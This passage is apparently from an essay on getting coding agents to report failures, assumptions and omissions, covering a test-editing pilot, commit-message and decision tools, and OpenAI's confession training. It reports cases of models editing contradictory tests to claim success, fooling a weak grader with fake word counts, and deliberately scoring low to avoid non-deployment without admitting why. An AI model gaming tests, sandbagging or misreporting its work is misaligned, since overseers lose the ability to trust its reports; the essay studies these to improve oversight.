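The agent also needs permission to report failure. *Truthgate* (2026) includes a pilot in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to repair short Python programs and submit either "done" or "not done" with a report. In the impossible version of each task, one test contradicted the others. When the instructions didn't forbid editing the tests, the agent changed the contradictory test and submitted "done" in 9 of 12 runs. Someone judging by its actions alone would have counted nine false claims of success, but all nine reports disclosed the edit. When the instructions forbade such edits and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the agent submitted "not done" in all 12 runs. The instructions changed in two ways at once, so the results don't show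 which change made the difference. Real projects also rarely contain a single obvious contradiction.

Some companies publish rules that require this kind of disclosure. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an agent that can't complete a task within the agreed limits "should notify the user and seek approval". The rules also treat it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. That covers an agent that knows it skipped the reports service and doesn't mention it, but not one that forgot. Models don't always behave as such rules require, as the misleading reports in the experiments by Smyth and colleagues show.

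### Questions and stated assumptions

A task list doesn't help with the assumption about cents. The agent could mark billing and orders as done, cite the right log entries, and still undercharge every customer.

OpenAI's rules ask a model to try to fill a gap from the available files or other trusted sources first, and to question the user only if it remains uncertain. The model should then compare the cost of a wrong assumption with the inconvenience of a question. If *p* is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

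pC > q

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the services store cents, and a wrong unit would cost the company 10,000 dollars before anyone noticed. The expected loss is 500 dollars, so asking is well worth a minute of the user's time. Asking what to name a new variable is not worth it, even if the agent has no idea which name the user would prefer.

For minor gaps, the rules suggest that the model state an assumption the user can correct. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. In another example, an agent booking a trip to London lists its plan, including "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and asks for corrections before it spends any money.

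An agent can state an assumption even when nobody is there to answer. One example in the rules is a request to translate code into JavaScript and return only code. The model adds a comment that the code is for Node.js, a common environment for such programs, instead of asking where it will run. The payment agent could have written "amount must be in whole cents" in the adapter. It could also have added a line that stops the program when an amount isn't a whole number. That line would catch a price stored as 49.99 dollars, but not one stored as 50 dollars.

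The agent can also fill in a specification before it writes any code, using a template with a section for assumptions. Each entry can give the assumption, how to check it, and what goes wrong if it is false. The section heading prompts the agent to search for assumptions, which it might not do otherwise. Su and Cardie showed that models that look for ambiguity also find it in clear questions, so a template may bring up several assumptions that don't matter along with one that does, such as the unit of payment.

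Programmers already use tools that write such documents, including Amazon's Kiro and the Plan Mode in Claude Code. But *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against its plan and lost track of their decisions in long prose, especially after several revisions. A specification is also written before the agent starts work, so it misses the gaps that the agent discovers only while working. The agent therefore has to keep the assumptions section up to date.

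Questions and templates don't reveal assumptions the agent never notices. The formula above needs a value for *p*, and an agent that hasn't thought about units has no estimate to put in it. The user's false assumptions are a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the rules clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

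### Lore: reasons in commit messages

Stetsenko proposes Lore, a format that uses the commit message to keep the reasoning that a diff loses. The first line gives the purpose of the change, and a short paragraph can add background. The labeled lines that follow are git trailers, which git can already search. All nine labels are optional.

| Field | Content | Possible entry for the payment adapter |
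|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A rule that shaped the decision and may still apply | The public interface must not change |
| Rejected | An alternative and the reason against it | Call version 4 directly: would change the public interface |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high | Medium |
| Scope-risk | How much the change could affect: narrow, moderate or wide | Moderate |
| Reversibility | Clean, migration needed or irreversible | Clean |
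| Directive | An instruction to whoever changes the code next | Do not rename `charge` without checking for outside programs |
| Tested | What the author checked, and how | Billing and orders, with a stand-in for the library |
| Not-tested | What the author did not check, and why | Whether both services store cents: did not open the data models |
| Related | Earlier commits that bear on this one | The commit that introduced version 3 |

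An agent that later edits the adapter would first run `lore context` to load the history of decisions about that file. The "Rejected" lines should keep it from retrying approaches that were already rejected, and another command checks for constraints that may be out of date.

Architecture decision records are separate files that people have to keep up to date, whereas a commit message stays attached to the exact change it describes. Stetsenko considers the records better for decisions that affect a whole system and Lore better for the far more common small ones, such as how one function handles errors. But because a commit message can't be changed, if the agent gives a false reason, the correction has to go in a later commit, and a reader has to find both.

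Lore is mainly a method for recording reasons. It has no field for assumptions, although "Not-tested" can hold the ones the agent noticed. It is poorly suited to recording omissions, because a commit message describes a change and an omission doesn't produce one. The agent could mention the reports service in the message about billing and orders, but a developer who looks up the history of the reports service would probably not see it. The fields are also optional, so if a message has no "Rejected" line, the reader can't tell whether the agent considered only one design or considered others and didn't write them down.

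Stetsenko argues for Lore but offers no measurements, and proposes a test in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages. The test would compare how often agents succeed, how quickly they reach a correct solution, how often they propose something the team has already rejected, and how many rounds of review each change needs. These measures are useful, but with only one team on each side, a difference in results could easily be due to differences between the people on the teams.

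Stetsenko also concedes that reviewers may approve poor entries without thinking, and that the format doesn't make an agent's statements trustworthy. The proposal assumes that agents already have the context of their decisions and only need to write it down. That is plausible for designs the agent explicitly compared in its reasoning, but less safe for what caused a choice, since the models that Hao and colleagues tested often failed to name text in their own reasoning that had changed their answers.

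### Aporia: decisions that the programmer can edit

Kasibatla and colleagues built Aporia to involve the programmer before the agent has made its choices. It is an extension for a common code editor, and it works in four steps:

1. The programmer types a goal, such as restricting who can see a paper on a website for conference submissions.
2. An agent reads the code and asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. One is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer can open each question to see arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.
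3. Each answer becomes an entry in a list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can edit or withdraw entries and add decisions that the agent didn't ask about. A second agent writes a set of tests for every decision.
4. When the programmer is satisfied, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

The design adapts the QOC notation, but the agent does most of the writing that designers found so tedious.

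Fourteen people tried Aporia, six of them professional software engineers and the rest students. Each had 25 minutes for a task with Aporia and 25 minutes for a different one with Claude Code. The researchers varied the order, and both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to give conference organizers a ranked list of suitable reviewers. Afterward, without access to the code, participants described the rules they believed their program followed. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the programs did.

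| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the participant described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that conflicted with the program | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the program that the participant didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

In one conflict, a participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open any paper's PDF. Such conflicts were significantly less common with Aporia. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that Aporia made people aware of more of the choices in their programs.

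Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but this overstates the difference because every answer to a question counted as a decision, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Better evidence is that nine participants said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. When asked afterward how they had realized there was a decision to make, Aporia users most often credited its questions, while Claude Code users mostly cited their own knowledge.

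Aporia helps most with assumptions, because it turns choices the agent would have made silently into questions. It also keeps the arguments for and against each answer, but the agent generated these, and the programmer may have said yes for another reason or for none. Omissions are easier to find because the programmer can use the Decision Bank as a checklist when testing the program.

The agent can still leave questions unasked, which Kasibatla and colleagues name as a risk. Programmers can add their own decisions, but only about things that occur to them. Aporia also handles only decisions about behavior that a test can check, such as "Should outside programs still be able to import `charge`?" "Do billing and orders store cents?" is a question of fact, and if a programmer clicks yes without looking, the agent's assumption enters the record unchecked. Because the questions come before the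 code, the record can also miss choices that the third agent makes while writing the code.

The study covered short, open-ended tasks with many decisions, and Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the method suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug. Several participants said they would prefer an ordinary agent when they had clear goals or wanted a quick edit.

### Confessions: training a model to report its failures

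Lists, templates and commit fields all depend on the agent filling them in honestly. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train for this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) defines a confession as a second output, which the model writes after its main answer when a system message requests it. The confession has three parts:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, limits and goals that the answer should have met
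- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so if a model cheats on a task and admits doing so, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission.

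In OpenAI's example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It didn't count properly, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model marked the length instruction as not met and explained that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then earns more reward on average. If a false confession also fools the grader half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average when the grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because a model that cheated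 can point to the exact place where it did so.

OpenAI tested this on the word-count task, using the same weak grader for the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly all of its failures.

In a broader set of tests designed to provoke bad behavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, not only those with violations. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

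Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This suggests the model was rarely deceptive, but the user still lacks the same information. An agent that forgot the changelog may forget it again when it lists the instructions, although rereading the request gives it another chance. An agent that never thought about units will probably not list them as an uncertainty.

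The 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, a model that had behaved badly was much more likely to report clearly that it had failed an instruction, instead of reporting uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model rarely falsely confessed. The improvement may reflect more thorough reports as well as greater honesty, since the comparison doesn't separate the two.

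Results got worse on one test, in which the model had read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. When a monitoring model had to judge whether something like a hint had influenced an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace. Confessions are therefore better suited to recording omissions than reasons. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer our questions honestly and still not mention what we didn't know to ask about.

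OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. A confession covers the model's last answer, so the error rates may not apply to an agent session with hundreds of tool calls. Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as a small add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

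### The report that the payment agent should have written

A user doesn't need special training or software to ask for a report with the same kinds of content. Suppose the payment agent had deliberately left the reports service for later so that the user could check the adapter first. Its closing message could then have consisted of the lines in the left-hand column. The right-hand column, added for the reader, shows what the mechanical log could confirm.

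| The agent's report | Could the log confirm it? |
|---|---|
| **Billing and orders:** moved to version 4 through a shared adapter. | Yes |
| **Reports:** not moved. I stopped so that you can check the adapter on two services first. | The omission, but not the reason |
| **Public interface:** unchanged. `charge` keeps its name and arguments. | Yes, from the diff |
| **Tests:** updated for billing and orders, not reports. All 36 pass, but they use a stand-in for the payment library. | Yes, except for the stand-in, which the user can find in the test files |
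| **Changelog:** no entry yet. It should cover all three services. | The omission, but not the reason |
| **Assumption:** billing and orders store amounts in cents. I did not check this. If they store dollars, customers will pay one hundredth of what they owe. | Only that there is no sign of a check |
| **Rejected:** calling version 4 directly from each service, because you asked for an unchanged public interface. | No |

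If the agent had forgotten the reports service, the second line would be false, and nothing in the log would show that. The user would still learn from the rest of the report that the service is on version 3, that the tests don't settle the question of units, and which fact to check before any customer pays.

### The cost in length and attention

This report is about 110 words long, compared with 22 for the agent's original message. At 240 words a minute, it takes about 22 seconds longer to read. A developer who receives 30 such reports a day would spend 11 more minutes reading them, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one billing error.

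The report quickly gets longer as the request grows. A task with 60 requirements would produce 60 status lines, most of them marked "done". The agent can put the unfinished items, unchecked assumptions and decisions for the user at the top, and leave the rest in a list the user can open if needed. OpenAI's rules recommend a similar arrangement, with the key points first and a more detailed audit trail on request. The harness could also fill in the lines that the log can confirm, such as the number of tests that passed, so the model would have less to write and fewer facts to get wrong.

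Shortening has a limit, because CtxGap's targeted summaries lost most of their advantage when Xu and colleagues restricted them to the length of an ordinary summary. The agent has to choose what to include, because a list of 20 trivial assumptions could hide the one about cents. The Model Spec offers a useful test, which is whether an uncertainty "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The assumption that version 4 accepts a payment of 1,001 dollars fails this test, but the assumption about cents passes because the user should check the unit before releasing the change.

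People may pay little attention to even a well-chosen report. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 security-related code changes proposed by coding agents in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. The quality of the commit messages had little effect on whether maintainers accepted a change or how long they took, whereas earlier studies of changes proposed by humans had found that clear reasons helped. The maintainers may have judged the code directly or learned to expect little from agents' messages. The data end in August 2025, so they don't show how people treat reports from current agents.

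Layout also affects what people read. Participants in the Aporia study kept returning to the Decision Bank, which they could take in at a glance, and rated it 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always look at them, even though each test case had a one-line summary. Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that developers working quickly with an agent will ignore anything they can't skim.

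The agent can also shorten its report by doing more of the work. Opening the data models for billing and orders would take one or two more tool calls. If they store cents, the agent can delete the longest line of the report, and if they store dollars, it can fix the adapter.
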